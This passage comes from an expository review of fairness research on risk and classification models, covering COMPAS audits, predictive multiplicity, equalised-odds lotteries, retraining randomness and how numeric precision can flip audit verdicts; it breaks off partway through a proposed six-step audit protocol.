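| Logistic regression, recomputed | 29% and 21% | 8 | 37% and 53% | 16 |
| Simple forest ensemble, recomputed | 20% and 10% | 10 | 27% and 54% | 27 |
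| Super forest ensemble, recomputed | 30% and 17% | 13 | 34% and 51% | 17 |

The forests' false positive and false negative rates both differ between white and non-white defendants by more than a tolerance of 5 points. As in ProPublica's audit, non-white defendants who were not re-arrested are more likely to be wrongly flagged, and white defendants who were re-arrested are more likely to be missed. The gaps are smaller than the 21 and 20 points ProPublica found for the commercial score. This may be partly because ProPublica compared white defendants only with Black defendants, not with all non-white defendants.

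Abstaining widens the FNR gap. Among the non-white defendants for whom it makes a prediction, the simple forest ensemble flags 46%, and 49% were re-arrested. Among the white defendants for whom it makes a prediction, it flags only 21%, although 32% were re-arrested. When the forests agree on a white defendant, they mostly predict no re-arrest, including for many who were later re-arrested.

The implied base rate of 39% for white defendants also suggests that the file still contains ProPublica's two-year error, since Barenstein's corrected rate was 30%. The models therefore learned from a file with too many recidivists. The effect on their stability is unknown.

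### What remains of the claim on other datasets

Cooper and colleagues give random-forest results for 16 combinations of a task and a protected attribute. Both gaps are within 5 points in 14 of the published results, but in only 10 after the same conversion. The four that drop out are COMPAS, a German credit file, and New York mortgages compared by ethnicity and by race. The German file has only 690 people, so chance could explain its gap. For the super ensembles, only about half of the 16 combinations stay within 5 points.

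On Old Adult, the conversion reverses one gap. The published FNR is higher for men, at 11.6% against 5.3% for women, but the file contains far more men than women with high incomes. The forests wrongly predicted low incomes for 46% of the women who had high incomes and 37% of the men who did.

The claim that "most benchmarks are close to fair" therefore holds for the average forest, though by a narrower margin than Cooper and colleagues believed, and it does not hold for COMPAS. Their warning about small experiments does not depend on the disputed rates. Group error rates varied widely among the individual models they trained, and the average gap may not match the gap in any single model.

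The self-consistency results also still hold, because the measure does not use recorded outcomes. In the study, some classifiers do come close to satisfying group fairness while their individual decisions are unstable, but on datasets that get less attention than COMPAS. The table gives recomputed gaps between men and women for three of these cases. The public insurance task is to predict who has public health insurance, using census data on 138,554 Californians.

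| Task and type of model | Self-consistency below 0.75 | FPR gap | FNR gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public insurance, random forests | 48% | 1 | 3 |
| Public insurance, logistic regression | 1–2% | Under 1 | 4 |
| Credit card default in Taiwan, decision trees | 57% of women, 60% of men | 2 | 1 |

The Taiwanese case is a weak example, because the trees were wrong about 27–29% of people and logistic regression about only 18–21%. The insurance task is better evidence, because forests and logistic regression both had an error of about 32% and both kept the gaps between men and women within 5 points on average. Yet the forests gave unstable decisions to nearly half of the people, while logistic regression gave them to hardly anyone. An auditor who looked only at error rates by sex could not have told which method was unstable.

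Logistic regression was stable partly because it rarely predicted public insurance, and it missed about 70% of the people who had it. The forests missed about half. Logistic regression flagged about 16% of people and the forests about 33%, so a typical pair with one model of each type must disagree about at least 17% of people. Bootstrapping within one method cannot reveal this disagreement. Two runs of logistic regression would almost always give a person the same answer, but that answer might still depend on the developer's choice of method.

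### Searching for the models that disagree

Marx and colleagues asked what could happen if a developer chose any linear model nearly as accurate as the best one. They used integer programming, a form of exact optimisation, to search for models that would change the decisions people receive, rather than sampling models at random.

The experiments used a version of the COMPAS data with 18 yes-or-no features, such as age band, sex and number of prior offences. Cases with the rarer outcome were repeated until both outcomes were equally common, which reportedly hardly affected the results. The best linear model misclassified 32.7% of the training cases and 33.4% of the test cases, so it was not overfitted. The experiments then allowed any linear model whose training error was at most one percentage point higher than the best model's.

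To calculate ambiguity, they found, for each defendant, the most accurate linear model that reversed the best model's decision about that person. If this model was within the one-point margin, the defendant counted as ambiguous, and about 44% of defendants did. To calculate discrepancy, they found the model within the margin that changed the most decisions compared with the best model. It changed 17% of them.

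In one case, the best model flagged a defendant, but the search found an alternative model with exactly the same training and test error that did not. The developer of the original model would have had no statistical argument for preferring it to the alternative.

Marx and colleagues prove that discrepancy cannot exceed twice the best model's error plus the margin, a limit of 66% here. The measured discrepancy was much lower, at 17%, which suggests that accurate linear models share most of their mistakes. Across eight recidivism datasets from the United States, ambiguity at the one-point margin ranged from 4% to 53%, so the COMPAS figure is towards the high end.

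For violent re-arrest, a separate task built from the same data, 72.9% of African American defendants had conflicting predictions, compared with 37.2% of white defendants. This does not contradict the near-zero racial distance that Cooper and colleagues found, since the outcome, groups, models and measure all differ. But given this disparity, their result cannot support a general claim that unstable predictions in Broward County affect all races equally.

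### Why 44% and one half measure different things

The share of defendants who were ambiguous (44%) and the share whose self-consistency was below 0.7 (half) measure different quantities, because only self-consistency depends on how many models disagree.

Suppose each model in a large pool has a 1% chance of differing from the usual prediction for any given person, independently of the others. Two models then agree about a person 98% of the time, however many models the researcher trains. But ambiguity rises with the number of models, from about 10% with 11 models to 64% with 101 and nearly 100% with 1,001.

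Marx and colleagues demonstrated the effect on the COMPAS data with an exact search. They also trained 1,100 logistic regression models, which is closer to what a developer might do in practice. Within the same one-point margin, ambiguity among these models was only 10% and discrepancy 7%. This approach missed most of the conflicts because the models differed only in how strongly the training method penalised large weights. The exact search covered every permitted linear model, including ones that no ordinary training method would produce. Its figure of 44% is therefore best read as the share of defendants whose decision someone could reverse by choosing a model deliberately. It overstates how often an ordinary retraining would reverse decisions.

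The accuracy requirements also differ. Cooper and colleagues set none, so some of their forests may have been noticeably less accurate than others, and a defender of the institution could reasonably say that disagreement from those forests should not count. That objection does not apply to the 44%, since every model behind that figure is within one point of the best model's accuracy.

Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun extended the approach to models that output probabilities in *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022). They counted a conflict when a person's estimated risk changed by at least 20 percentage points. With a 1% margin on training loss, a single competing model could change the estimates of 5.4% of people in the COMPAS data by that much, a larger share than in two medical datasets. Ambiguity was most severe in one of the medical datasets, on sleep apnoea,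 so datasets can rank differently on the two measures. The results also changed considerably when the researchers defined good models by ranking performance or calibration instead of training loss.

An institution with many models that perform nearly equally well might use fairness to choose among them. Marx and colleagues tried this by looking for the permitted models with the smallest difference in accuracy between African American defendants and everyone else. They found 102 competing models that were also within 1% of the best on this criterion. Requiring the two groups to have nearly equal false positive rates and nearly equal false negative rates instead would probably rule out more models.

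## Experiments that impose equal error rates

A developer can impose nearly equal error rates across groups, either during training or by changing a finished model's decisions. In experiments, doing so usually doesn't make the treatment of individuals more consistent, but the size of the effect on consistency, and sometimes its direction, depends on the method.

### Two thresholds and a lottery

Hardt and colleagues proposed the best-known method in the paper that introduced equalised odds. Their post-processing method leaves the trained model unchanged and converts its scores into decisions differently for each group. The developer needs past scores, outcomes and group membership to set the rule, but only each new person's score and group to apply it.

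The method starts with each group's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the TPR against the FPR at each threshold. A high threshold, at which the classifier flags almost nobody, gives a point near the bottom left of the graph, and a low one gives a point near the top right. The better the score separates people with the outcome from people without it, the closer the curve comes to the top left corner.

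Equalised odds requires every group to be at the same point on this graph. With one threshold per group, that is possible only where the groups' curves meet. Two curves may cross at a useful point, or they may meet only at the ends, where the classifier flags nobody or everybody. Small and colleagues note that with more than two groups, all the curves are highly unlikely to cross at one useful point.

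A court can mix thresholds by applying a strict one to randomly chosen members of a group and a lenient one to the rest. The group's error rates then lie on the straight line between the points for the two thresholds. With the right thresholds and odds, the court can reach any point between the curve and the diagonal, which represents guessing. In this invented example, the score works less well for group B.

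| Rule | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|
| Group B, single threshold | 30% | 70% |
| Group A, strict threshold | 5% | 55% |
| Group A, lenient threshold | 80% | 100% |
| Group A, lenient for one third and strict for two thirds | 30% | 70% |

The mixed rule gives group A exactly the same error rates as group B. It always flags members of group A who score above both thresholds, never flags those below both, and flags those in between at random with a one-in-three chance. The range in between contains 75% of the group's non-reoffenders and 45% of its reoffenders. If the court drew lots again for someone in this range, the decision would change 44% of the time.

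The rule also makes the tool deliberately worse for group A. Suppose a single threshold with the same FPR of 30% would have caught 85% of the group's reoffenders. The court gives up that higher detection rate because it cannot match it for group B. Hardt and colleagues consider this a useful incentive, since the institution can improve its overall performance only by predicting better for the group it serves worst. Individuals in groups with more informative scores are therefore subject to the lottery, while the worst-served group can keep an ordinary threshold.

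Equal opportunity, which equalises only the TPR, needs no lottery. The court could choose a single threshold that flags 70% of group A's reoffenders and accept the resulting FPR.

### Lotteries for loans and for COMPAS labels

Small and colleagues examined how this method affects people with similar scores. They began with credit scores, which Hardt and colleagues had also used. Here a higher score is better, and the favourable decision is a loan. The rule that equalises error rates across races gives every white applicant with a score from 25 up to 50 a 50% chance of a loan.

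An applicant with a score of 25 therefore has the same chance as one with 49.5, although the first is 6.6 times as likely to default. An applicant with 24.5 has no chance, despite being only 1.03 times as likely to default as the applicant with 25. For Black applicants, the lottery covers scores from 23.5 to 85 and gives a 97.2% chance. White applicants cannot get that chance at any score, nor can Black applicants get a 50% chance. Small and colleagues regard this difference as a separate kind of unfairness, and propose that any chance available to one group should be available to the others at some score.

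The difference in treatment between scores of 24.5 and 25 is a weaker objection to the lottery than it seems, because an ordinary threshold at 25 would raise the chance from zero to 100% at that score. The lottery raises it by 50 percentage points at 25 and by another 50 at a score of 50. The lottery's distinctive faults are that it ignores real differences in risk across a wide range of scores and leaves the result to chance.

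For COMPAS, Small and colleagues rescaled the commercial tool's own scores and divided people into four groups by race and sex. When they chose each group's threshold for accuracy alone, the gap on their measure of equalised odds was 14.8 percentage points. The lottery rule reduced it to almost zero. The table gives the chance of a high-risk label under that rule.

| Rescaled COMPAS score | White men | White women | Black women | Black men |
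|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0% | 4.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 30 | 11.6% | 4.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 40 | 11.6% | 100% | 93% | 0% |
| 50 | 100% | 100% | 93% | 100% |

Black men have a single threshold at 48, because the score works least well for them at the error rates the rule has to match. White men who score at least 24 but below 41 enter the lottery, and those who score 41 or higher always get the label. A man at the top of the lottery range is almost twice as likely to reoffend as a man at the bottom.

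The differences across a row are larger than those within a column. At a score of 40, a white woman always gets the label and a Black man never does. Small and colleagues do not count this as unequal treatment of similar people, because they consider a difference in group too large for two people to be similar. However, Flores and colleagues found that Black and white defendants had fairly similar re-arrest rates at each level of the COMPAS score. If similarity means having a similar risk of re-arrest, the rule treats some similar defendants very differently.

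### Smooth curves in place of the lottery

Small and colleagues propose replacing the flat lottery with a curve. A person's chance of being flagged then starts at zero at the lower threshold, never falls as the score rises, and reaches 100% at the upper threshold without a jump. They tried four shapes, from two joined straight lines to a fourth-order polynomial, and for each one searched again for the thresholds that equalise error rates.

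Accuracy on COMPAS stayed at about 67.5%, and the remaining gaps in error rates between groups were a few hundredths of a percentage point at most. The gaps were this small because the rule was fitted closely to the recorded data, and they would be larger for new defendants. For credit, the applicant with a score of 49.5 became between 2.6 and 5.25 times as likely to get a loan as the applicant with a score of 25, depending on the shape.

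The curves satisfy the Lipschitz condition for scores, since there is now a limit on how fast the chance of a high-risk label can change with the score, but that limit can still be high. With the straight-line version, a white man's chance rises by about one percentage point per point of score between 20 and 38.5, then by 18 per point until it reaches 100% at 43. With the cubic version, a white woman's chance rises from zero to 95% between scores of 33 and 36, and the chances of two white women one point apart can differ by almost 50 percentage points.

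Treating similar scores alike also makes decisions consistent only if similar defendants receive similar scores. Small and colleagues assume that they do, but outsiders cannot check this because the COMPAS formula is secret. They mention a Mr Rodriguez, who was wrongly denied parole because of an error in his COMPAS assessment. A smooth curve reduces the effect of a small error in the score, but not of a large one.

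Decisions between the thresholds remain random. Under the flat lottery, a white man with a score of 40 has a 12% chance of the label, and two draws would give different results 21% of the time. Under the straight-line curve, his chance is 46%, and two draws would differ half the time. The curve can also subject more people to chance. For white loan applicants, the range of scores with an uncertain result grows from 25–50 to 9.5–52. Small and colleagues leave it to future work to find curves that expose the fewest people to chance.

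### Tests of similar treatment on the COMPAS data

Other methods change the training process or the data instead of the final threshold. *Auditing ML Models for Individual Bias and Unfairness* (Xue, Yurochkin and Sun, 2020) tested three of them on models trained on the COMPAS data. It counted two defendants as similar only if their records were identical except for race or sex.

The test takes each defendant whom the model classified correctly, changes the recorded race or sex, and checks whether the classification becomes wrong. The result is the increase in the error rate if every change that would cause an error were made. A result of 0.15 means that 15% of defendants received a correct classification that depended on their race or sex. In one audit, a plain logistic regression correctly flagged 50 men over 45 whom it would have cleared had they been women.

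The table gives averages over 50 runs. Xue and colleagues report one error-rate gap and the signed average of both gaps, so the other gap can be calculated to within a point or two.

| Training method | Rise in error rate | Error-rate gaps between groups | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain logistic regression | 0.06 | 19 and 27 points | 67% |
| Reweighting | 0.15 | 1 and 5 points | 66% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 0.18 | 1 and 9 points | 65% |
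| Learned fair representations | 0.07 | 6 and 12 points | 66% |
| Penalised logistic regression | 0.02 | 15 and 23 points | 66% |

Reweighting changes how much each past case counts in training. It brought the average gaps to about the five-point tolerance, but it more than doubled the share of defendants whose correct classification depended on race or sex. This happened because the model gave race a large weight and equalised error rates by treating Black and white defendants with the same record differently.

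Adversarial debiasing, which trains the model against a second model that predicts people's group from the first one's predictions, had a similar effect. The third method, which transforms the features to hide group membership, hardly changed the similarity result. All three methods and plain regression failed the test because Xue and colleagues allowed a rise of only 0.0365. They took that limit from estimates of the share of US prisoners who are innocent, which is a rather arbitrary standard. A different limit could change which models pass, but not how they rank.

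Only the penalised regression passed. It pushes the weights of less useful features to zero, and in the example that Xue and colleagues describe, it dropped sex as a feature. It also left most of the original error-rate gaps in place.

The result depends largely on this definition of similarity. Any method that corrects for race by using race will do badly on a test that changes only race and sex. Anyone who agrees with Sandra Mayson that the same arrest record is weaker evidence about a Black defendant than about a white one would deny that the two records describe similar people.

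*Statistical Inference for Individual Fairness* (Maity, Xue and colleagues, 2021) used a broader definition of similarity, which ignores differences along the combinations of features that best predict race and sex. Its test alters each defendant's features in small steps to make the model's prediction as bad as it can while staying close to the original by this measure. A model fails if its loss, a graded measure of error, clearly rises by more than a quarter on average, a limit adapted from the four-fifths rule.

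They applied the test to a neural network and to a method called Reductions, which trains a series of models with different weights on the cases and combines them into one randomised classifier. On the COMPAS data, Reductions cut the signed average gap by race from 26 points to 4. It failed the similarity test in all ten runs, but its score of 1.76 was better than the ordinary network's 2.39. On the Adult income data, Reductions also narrowed the group gaps, but the similarity score worsened from 3.7 to 5.7.

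In both studies, methods for group parity did not produce similar treatment on the COMPAS data, but only one found that they made it worse. The studies used different models, methods and definitions of similarity, so this difference has no single obvious cause. The scores in the second study also measure how much a prediction deteriorates, which can happen without changing the decision about a person.

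Group parity and similar treatment sometimes improve together. Maity and colleagues also tested a network trained to treat similar people alike. On the COMPAS data, it passed their test every time, and its gap by sex fell from 22 points to 5, though its gap by race fell only from 26 to 24. Benítez-Peña and colleagues, in their 2026 review of methods that pursue both goals, report that adjusting the weight on each goal often finds settings that improve both. They also argue that relaxing the group criterion from exact to approximate parity reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it.

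### The same defendant under another fair rule

An institution that wants equal error rates must choose a method, and methods with the same group-level results may affect different people. According to Long and colleagues, *When Mitigating Bias Is Unfair* (Krco, Laugel and colleagues, 2023) examined whether the people affected by different interventions overlap.

The five rules that Small and colleagues built for COMPAS all start from the same scores, are about 67.4% accurate for white men, and match the error rates of the other groups to within 0.03 percentage points. The table gives a white man's chance of a high-risk label under each rule, calculated from the published thresholds and formulas.

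| Rule between the thresholds | Score of 30 | Score of 40 | Score of 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat lottery | 12% | 12% | 100% |
| Straight lines | 10% | 46% | 100% |
| Quadratic curve | 9% | 52% | 99% |
| Cubic curve | 0% | 78% | 86% |
| Fourth-order curve | 4% | 59% | 92% |

At a score of 40, the man's chance ranges from 12% to 78% across rules that all achieve near-perfect equalised odds. Neither accuracy nor equalised odds gives the court a reason to prefer one of these rules over another. Small and colleagues acknowledge that several solutions can satisfy both group and individual criteria, and suggest choosing among them on other grounds, such as smoothness or the number of people left to chance.

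### Retraining with a different random seed

Long and colleagues tested whether imposing equal error rates makes decisions depend more on the random seed. They trained ten versions of each baseline model on the same data, changing only the seed, and applied a fairness method to each. They then compared versions with similar accuracy and similar Mean EO, the average error-rate gap. They mainly measured the standard deviation of each person's scores across the versions. They did not use the COMPAS data.

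One experiment used 50,000 records from Brazil's college entrance exam. The models predicted whether a student's mark was above the median. One group was white and Asian students, and the other was all remaining students. The fairness methods reduced Mean EO from 0.28 to 0.04, while accuracy fell only from 67% to 66%.

The models predicted ninth-grade marks for 14,509 high-school students in the United States. Two of the methods, Reductions and reject-option classification, reduced the spread in individual scores for the more stable half of the students and sharply increased it for the other half. After an intervention, predictions were consistent for roughly half of the students and close to coin flips for about 20%.

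The consistency of decisions depends heavily on the method. Reject-option classification changes decisions in a zone near the threshold, in favour of the disadvantaged group and against the advantaged one. A slightly different score can move a student into or out of that zone. Another method, Leveraging, produced versions that agreed on 90% of the Brazilian students. Both methods output final decisions instead of graded scores, so they can be compared fairly, and the large difference between them suggests that parity need not make decisions unstable.

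Comparing the fairness methods with the original models is harder, because the spread of scores can differ even when decisions are equally unstable. Suppose five versions of an ordinary model give a student 0.48 and five give 0.52. With a threshold of 0.5, the student passes in half of the versions, and the spread is about 0.02. If a fairness method turns the same scores into zeros and ones, the spread rises to about 0.53, although the student still passes in half of the versions.

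Reject-option classification outputs only zeros and ones, and Reductions outputs mostly values close to zero or one. Some of the reported increase may therefore come from the change in output format. The same change could explain why the spread fell for the more stable half. Coin-flip decisions for a fifth of the American students are still a serious problem after the intervention. It is uncertain how many of those students already had unstable decisions under the original models, since Long and colleagues infer from the small spread of those models' scores that they mostly agreed.

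With Reductions, models held to strict and loose fairness limits had almost the same spread, and both had much more than the original models. This is consistent with the idea that the output format accounts for part of the increase. It also suggests that the instability comes from using the method at all rather than from getting closer to equal error rates. Long and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on their proof that a fairness limit can create several equally good models where there had been one.

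### Averaging the models

To make the results more stable, Long and colleagues average the scores of several models after the fairness method has changed them. If two institutions each average $m$ models from the same training process, the probability that their scores for one person differ by $\nu$ or more is at most

$$4e^{-\nu^2 m/2}.$$

The bound falls quickly as $m$ grows, but it starts high. An institution would need 877 models to guarantee that two averages differ by less than 0.1 with 95% probability. In the experiments, averaging far fewer models, 30 on the Brazilian data and 17 on the American data, was enough to reduce the spread for the least stable students to the level of the original single models.

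Again, a small spread does not guarantee a stable decision. If 60% of a large pool of models would flag a person, about 90% of averages of 30 yes-or-no decisions would flag that person, so averaging helps considerably. But if the pool is evenly split, the average will be close to 0.5 however many models it includes, and a second average could easily fall on the other side of 0.5. Long and colleagues' theorem about decisions assumes that few people have average scores near the threshold, so it is least useful for people on whom the models are almost evenly split. The ensemble that Cooper and colleagues designed would abstain from deciding those cases.

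Averaging may also undo the equal error rates. Suppose three models each have an FPR of 20% in both groups. In group A, each model wrongly flags different people, so a majority vote flags no non-reoffenders. In group B, all three wrongly flag the same people, so a majority vote flags 20% of non-reoffenders. The majority vote therefore has an FPR gap of 20 percentage points, even though none of the models has a gap.

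Long and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof against this, though Mean EO stayed low in their experiments. In Cooper and colleagues' COMPAS results, however, the average gaps were larger for ensembles of bagged forests than for single forests. Those ensembles also abstained on some defendants, which may account for part of the increase. Even so, an institution would need to measure its error rates again after averaging its models.

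## Repeated audits and the stability of a near pass

An auditor who finds that two groups' false positive rates differ by less than 5 percentage points has usually measured one model once, on one sample of people. A new sample, another training run or a different way of running the same model could push the gap past that limit.

### Sampling error

Suppose an auditor tests a classifier on 500 people without the outcome in one group and 350 in another, and the FPR is near 25% in both. A test set made from a quarter of the COMPAS data contains roughly that many non-white and white defendants with no new arrest. With $r$ for the FPR and $n_A$ and $n_B$ for the two numbers of people, the 95% interval extends on either side of the measured gap by

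$$1.96\sqrt{r(1-r)\left(\frac{1}{n_A}+\frac{1}{n_B}\right)} = 0.059,$$

or about 6 points. Even a measured gap of zero is therefore compatible with a true gap of more than 5 points. An audit of this size cannot show with 95% confidence that the classifier is within the tolerance, whatever it finds.

| True FPR gap | Chance of measuring a gap under 5 points |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 90% |
| 3 points | 74% |
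| 5 points | 50% |
| 8 points | 16% |
| 10 points | 5% |

A classifier with exactly equal false positive rates would fail one audit in ten, and one with a gap of 8 points would pass about one in six. Equalised odds also requires a small gap in false negative rates, so a fair classifier could fail an audit on either measure.

Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many people. An interval of plus or minus 2 points requires about 3,600 people without the outcome in each group, and plus or minus 1 point requires about 14,400. ProPublica's sampling error of about 3 points was small enough to establish a gap of 21 points, but it would have been too large to confirm that a measured gap of 3 points was within the tolerance.

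### The order of the training data

Retraining can also change the gap, even if the auditor reuses the test set. A neural network starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps, one batch of cases at a time. The training program usually shuffles the cases after each full pass through the data, called an epoch.

Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, separated the effect of the starting weights from that of the data order. They trained small networks on census records of 195,665 Californians to predict who earned more than $50,000, and measured the average of the TPR and FPR gaps between men and women. They varied both factors in 50 training runs, only the starting weights in another 50, and only the data order in another 50. The gap varied much more than overall performance did, and nearly all of its variation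 came from the data order.

They also tracked the gap from epoch 100 to epoch 300, after performance had settled. The gap rose and fell almost together in runs with the same data order but different starting weights (average correlation 0.94), but not in runs with the same starting weights and different data orders (0.04). It moved about as much between epochs of a single run as it did between separate runs, and it had still not settled after 3,000 epochs. A developer who stopped training one epoch earlier could therefore have reported a noticeably different gap.

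The TPR gap moves because individual predictions change. Among women with high incomes, the smallest subgroup in the data, the share of people whose prediction changed at least once was almost twice as high as in any other subgroup. The TPR for women is calculated from this subgroup's predictions.

A developer can exploit this. Ganesh and colleagues trained existing networks for one more epoch, ordering the data so that the last batches contained equal numbers of women with high and low incomes. This reduced the gap about as much as established fairness methods did. An order that ended with three low earners for every high earner among the women widened the gap. Both orders left overall performance nearly unchanged.

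These experiments did not include COMPAS, and they provide little evidence about simpler models. A logistic regression fitted to its optimum gives the same result regardless of the order of the training cases, but its fairness gap can still change if the training sample changes.

### 100,100 models of the COMPAS data

Cooper and colleagues examined that kind of change in an appendix. They split the COMPAS data at random 100 times and trained 1,001 logistic regressions on resampled data for each split, for a total of 100,100 models. Some models had a higher FPR for white defendants, but more had a higher FPR for non-white defendants. Large gaps were rarer than small ones.

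Like the study's other COMPAS results, the published rates are shares of each whole group and need the same correction. After that correction, the average FPR gap is between 8 and 9 points and the average FNR gap is about 15. The published standard deviations imply a standard deviation of roughly 3 points for the FPR gap and 5 for the FNR gap. If the gaps are close to normally distributed, about one model in eight would have an FPR gap within 5 points, and at most one or two in a hundred would have both gaps within 5 points.

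Each new split changes the defendants used to test the models as well as those used to train them, so not all of this variation comes from training. Sampling error alone would produce about as much variation in a test set of this size.

The appendix also lists the most extreme of 1,010 random forests. Two of them show how much results can vary between training runs. The rates below are approximate because they use the average base rates for the whole file.

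| | Forest 757 | Forest 639 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall error | 37% | 36% |
| FPR, non-white and white | 39% and 17% | 34% and 35% |
| FNR, non-white and white | 39% and 56% | 36% and 42% |

A researcher who had trained only one forest would have reported an FPR gap of about 23 points with forest 757 but almost none with forest 639. The appendix lists forest 639 as the model with the largest FPR gap against white defendants, but that gap nearly disappears after correction, as do those of the next two forests on the list. Retraining can clearly change the size of the FPR gap, but the forests therefore provide little evidence that it often reverses the gap's direction.

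Cooper and colleagues add that the 100 most accurate logistic regressions were closer to parity on average. This only weakly supports choosing models by accuracy, because the lowest errors probably came from splits that happened to have easy test cases.

### Twenty-eight ways to score one model

Even with a finished model, an analyst has to decide which groups to compare and which people to include. *One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2023) tested how much these decisions matter using multiverse analysis, a method from psychology that runs every combination of defensible choices and reports all the results.

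The task was to predict which people with low incomes had public health insurance. Nine design choices, such as how to group ages and where to set the cutoff, produced 61,440 models. Simson and colleagues then scored each model in 28 ways without changing any of its predictions. The 28 combined three decisions:

- compare every racial group separately, or white people with everyone else
- keep small racial groups in the test data, or drop them
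- use the whole test set or one of six parts of it, such as one county or citizens only

Equalised odds was measured as the larger of the gaps between groups in true positive rate and false positive rate. Each model was evaluated in 28 ways, and for 94.51% of the models the highest and lowest scores were at least 90 points apart. A model with a typical amount of variation had a gap of 64 points when every racial group was compared on the full test set, and no gap under another evaluation.

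Very small groups probably explain much of this. The smallest racial group made up about one in 10,000 people in the training data. If only two members of a group in the test set have the outcome, changing one decision changes the group's TPR by 50 percentage points. This can greatly affect the measure, which is the largest difference between any two groups. Merging the minority groups removes this noise but can hide a real disparity.

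The 94.51% figure therefore describes how much a dishonest analyst could manipulate the score. Careful analysts would disagree less, since few would drop small groups from a fairness audit, a practice that Simson and colleagues strongly discourage. Merging groups, however, is common. For example, the COMPAS gaps from Cooper and colleagues are between white defendants and all others. The study by Simson and colleagues covers only one task. They recommend publishing the scores from every evaluation, so that nobody can select the most favorable one unnoticed.

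### The same model with different arithmetic

In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) removed all these sources of variation by keeping the trained model, records, threshold and audit code fixed. They changed only how a computer carried out the calculation.

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round off the rest. Shorter formats are faster and need less memory. The table shows roughly how five formats store 0.123456789, and how many decisions changed when a 4-billion-parameter language model used each one.

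| Format | Stored value | Decisions changed, of 204,204 |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit (FP64) | 0.123456789 | Reference |
| Strict 32-bit (FP32) | 0.12345679 | 0 |
| TF32 | 0.12347 | 41 and 39 on two processors |
| 16-bit (BF16) | 0.12354 | 586 |
| 8-bit (FP8) | 0.125 | 3,654 |

TF32 is a mode on recent graphics processors that shortens the numbers going into large multiplications and adds up the results in 32 bits. Some widely used software turns it on by default. Adding the same numbers in a different order can also give a slightly different total, because each step is rounded.

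A rounding error changes a decision only if it is at least as large as the distance between a person's score and the threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, an error of −0.0001 reverses the decision for a person who scores 0.50003 but not for one who scores 0.6. The number of reversals in a group therefore depends on how many of its members score near the threshold, and on the size and direction of the errors.

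Zhang and Chu used four public datasets, on income, employment, mortgage decisions and hospital readmission of patients with diabetes. They trained three conventional types of model and used two language models as classifiers. Each language model received a record as text with a question, and its score for the record came from the relative strength of two possible answers, such as "yes" and "no".

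Strict 32-bit arithmetic changed none of the smaller language model's decisions on any of three processors. TF32 changed 41 on an NVIDIA H100, a data-centre processor, and 39 on an NVIDIA RTX 4090, a consumer one. The two sets had 22 people in common, compared with about 14 expected by chance among people equally close to the threshold, and most of the excess came from the mortgage data. For another 36 people, TF32 changed the decision on one of these two processors but not the other.

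Rerunning the model would not have revealed this. Every configuration that Zhang and Chu ran twice gave the same decisions both times, although a third run of one 16-bit configuration changed four decisions.

These reversals were rare compared with those caused by retraining. When Zhang and Chu retrained a small neural network with a new random seed, between 3.4% and 8.0% of its decisions changed on each dataset. Changing only the arithmetic altered at most 31 of that network's decisions on any dataset, and the shorter deployment formats altered at most 860.

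### An audit that changed from fail to pass

The verdict changed most clearly for the larger language model, which has 24 billion parameters. It classified 20,000 people as employed or not employed, and the audit compared men with women at a tolerance of 5 points. The strict 32-bit version failed both statistical parity and equalised odds, while an 8-bit version run with vLLM, a program for serving language models, passed both.

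| | Strict 32-bit | 16-bit, vLLM | 8-bit, vLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| People selected as employed | 44.7% | 46.1% | 54.4% |
| Statistical parity gap | 5.67 | 5.16 | 4.17 |
| Equalised odds gap | 5.15 | 4.64 | 3.94 |
| Statistical parity gap, equal numbers selected | 5.67 | 5.81 | 5.41 |
| Equalised odds gap, equal numbers selected | 5.15 | 5.13 | 4.81 |
| Statistical parity gap, survey-weighted | 5.50 | 5.15 | 4.78 |
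| Equalised odds gap, survey-weighted | 3.53 | 3.13 | 2.71 |

The 8-bit version raised 84% of the scores while the threshold stayed the same. Of the 2,156 decisions it changed, 2,044 selected someone the strict version had not selected. More than a tenth of the people in the audit got a different result from what a company would describe as the same model.

The smaller gaps do not show that the 8-bit version was fairer. When Zhang and Chu adjusted the threshold so that each version selected the same number of people, the 8-bit version failed on statistical parity. It still passed on equalised odds, but its improvement over the strict version was too small to distinguish from chance. The strict version had already passed on equalised odds when the sample was weighted to represent California's population.

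The 8-bit format was responsible for only one of the two changes. The 16-bit version in vLLM had already passed on equalised odds, and switching to 8 bits within vLLM then brought the statistical parity gap under 5 points.

The original verdict was already uncertain because of sampling error. The 95% intervals for the strict version were 4.3 to 7.0 points for statistical parity and 3.3 to 7.0 points for equalised odds, and both included the tolerance.

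### How often arithmetic changes a verdict

Across the two language models and two of the conventional types of model, deployment configurations changed 8 of 80 pass-fail verdicts at the thresholds fixed in advance. All eight were among the 22 verdicts whose sampling interval contained 5 points.

This pattern is useful but has an exception. Zhang and Chu examined a different threshold after seeing their main results. At that threshold, the 8-bit version of the smaller language model cut the equalised odds gap in the employment data from 7.4 points to 4.6 and reversed 10,214 of 75,763 decisions. The sampling interval for the original gap ran from 6.5 to 8.1 points, so an auditor would have considered that failure settled. A sampling interval therefore cannot show that a verdict will survive a large change in configuration.

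Changing only the arithmetic changed no verdicts under the tests planned in advance and only one with survey weights. In that case, a gap of 4.999 points became 5.01 on one processor and 5.03 on the other. Zhang and Chu say they did not find that ordinary changes of precision routinely reversed audits. No configuration changed a result under the four-fifths rule, the only criterion in the study that comes from regulation.

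Several results also come from models too inaccurate to deploy. The smaller language model was barely better than chance at predicting readmission, and at its original threshold it classified fewer than one person in a thousand as employed. The study included no real hiring, lending or medical decisions.

### Recording how the model was run

A company that knows its audit depends on the configuration could choose one that passes. Zhang and Chu therefore propose that the auditor, and not the company, set the conditions before scoring anyone. Their protocol has six steps:

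1. List the configurations to test, including the one in actual use, a strict 32-bit control and a more precise reference. Fix the groups, survey weights and tests at the same time.
2. Check that the computer really uses the stated settings.
3. Score every record at least twice under each configuration.
4. Count the changed decisions, and report the lowest and highest value of every fairness statistic.
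5. State whether the verdict is the same in every run, and state separately whether its sampling interval leaves it open.
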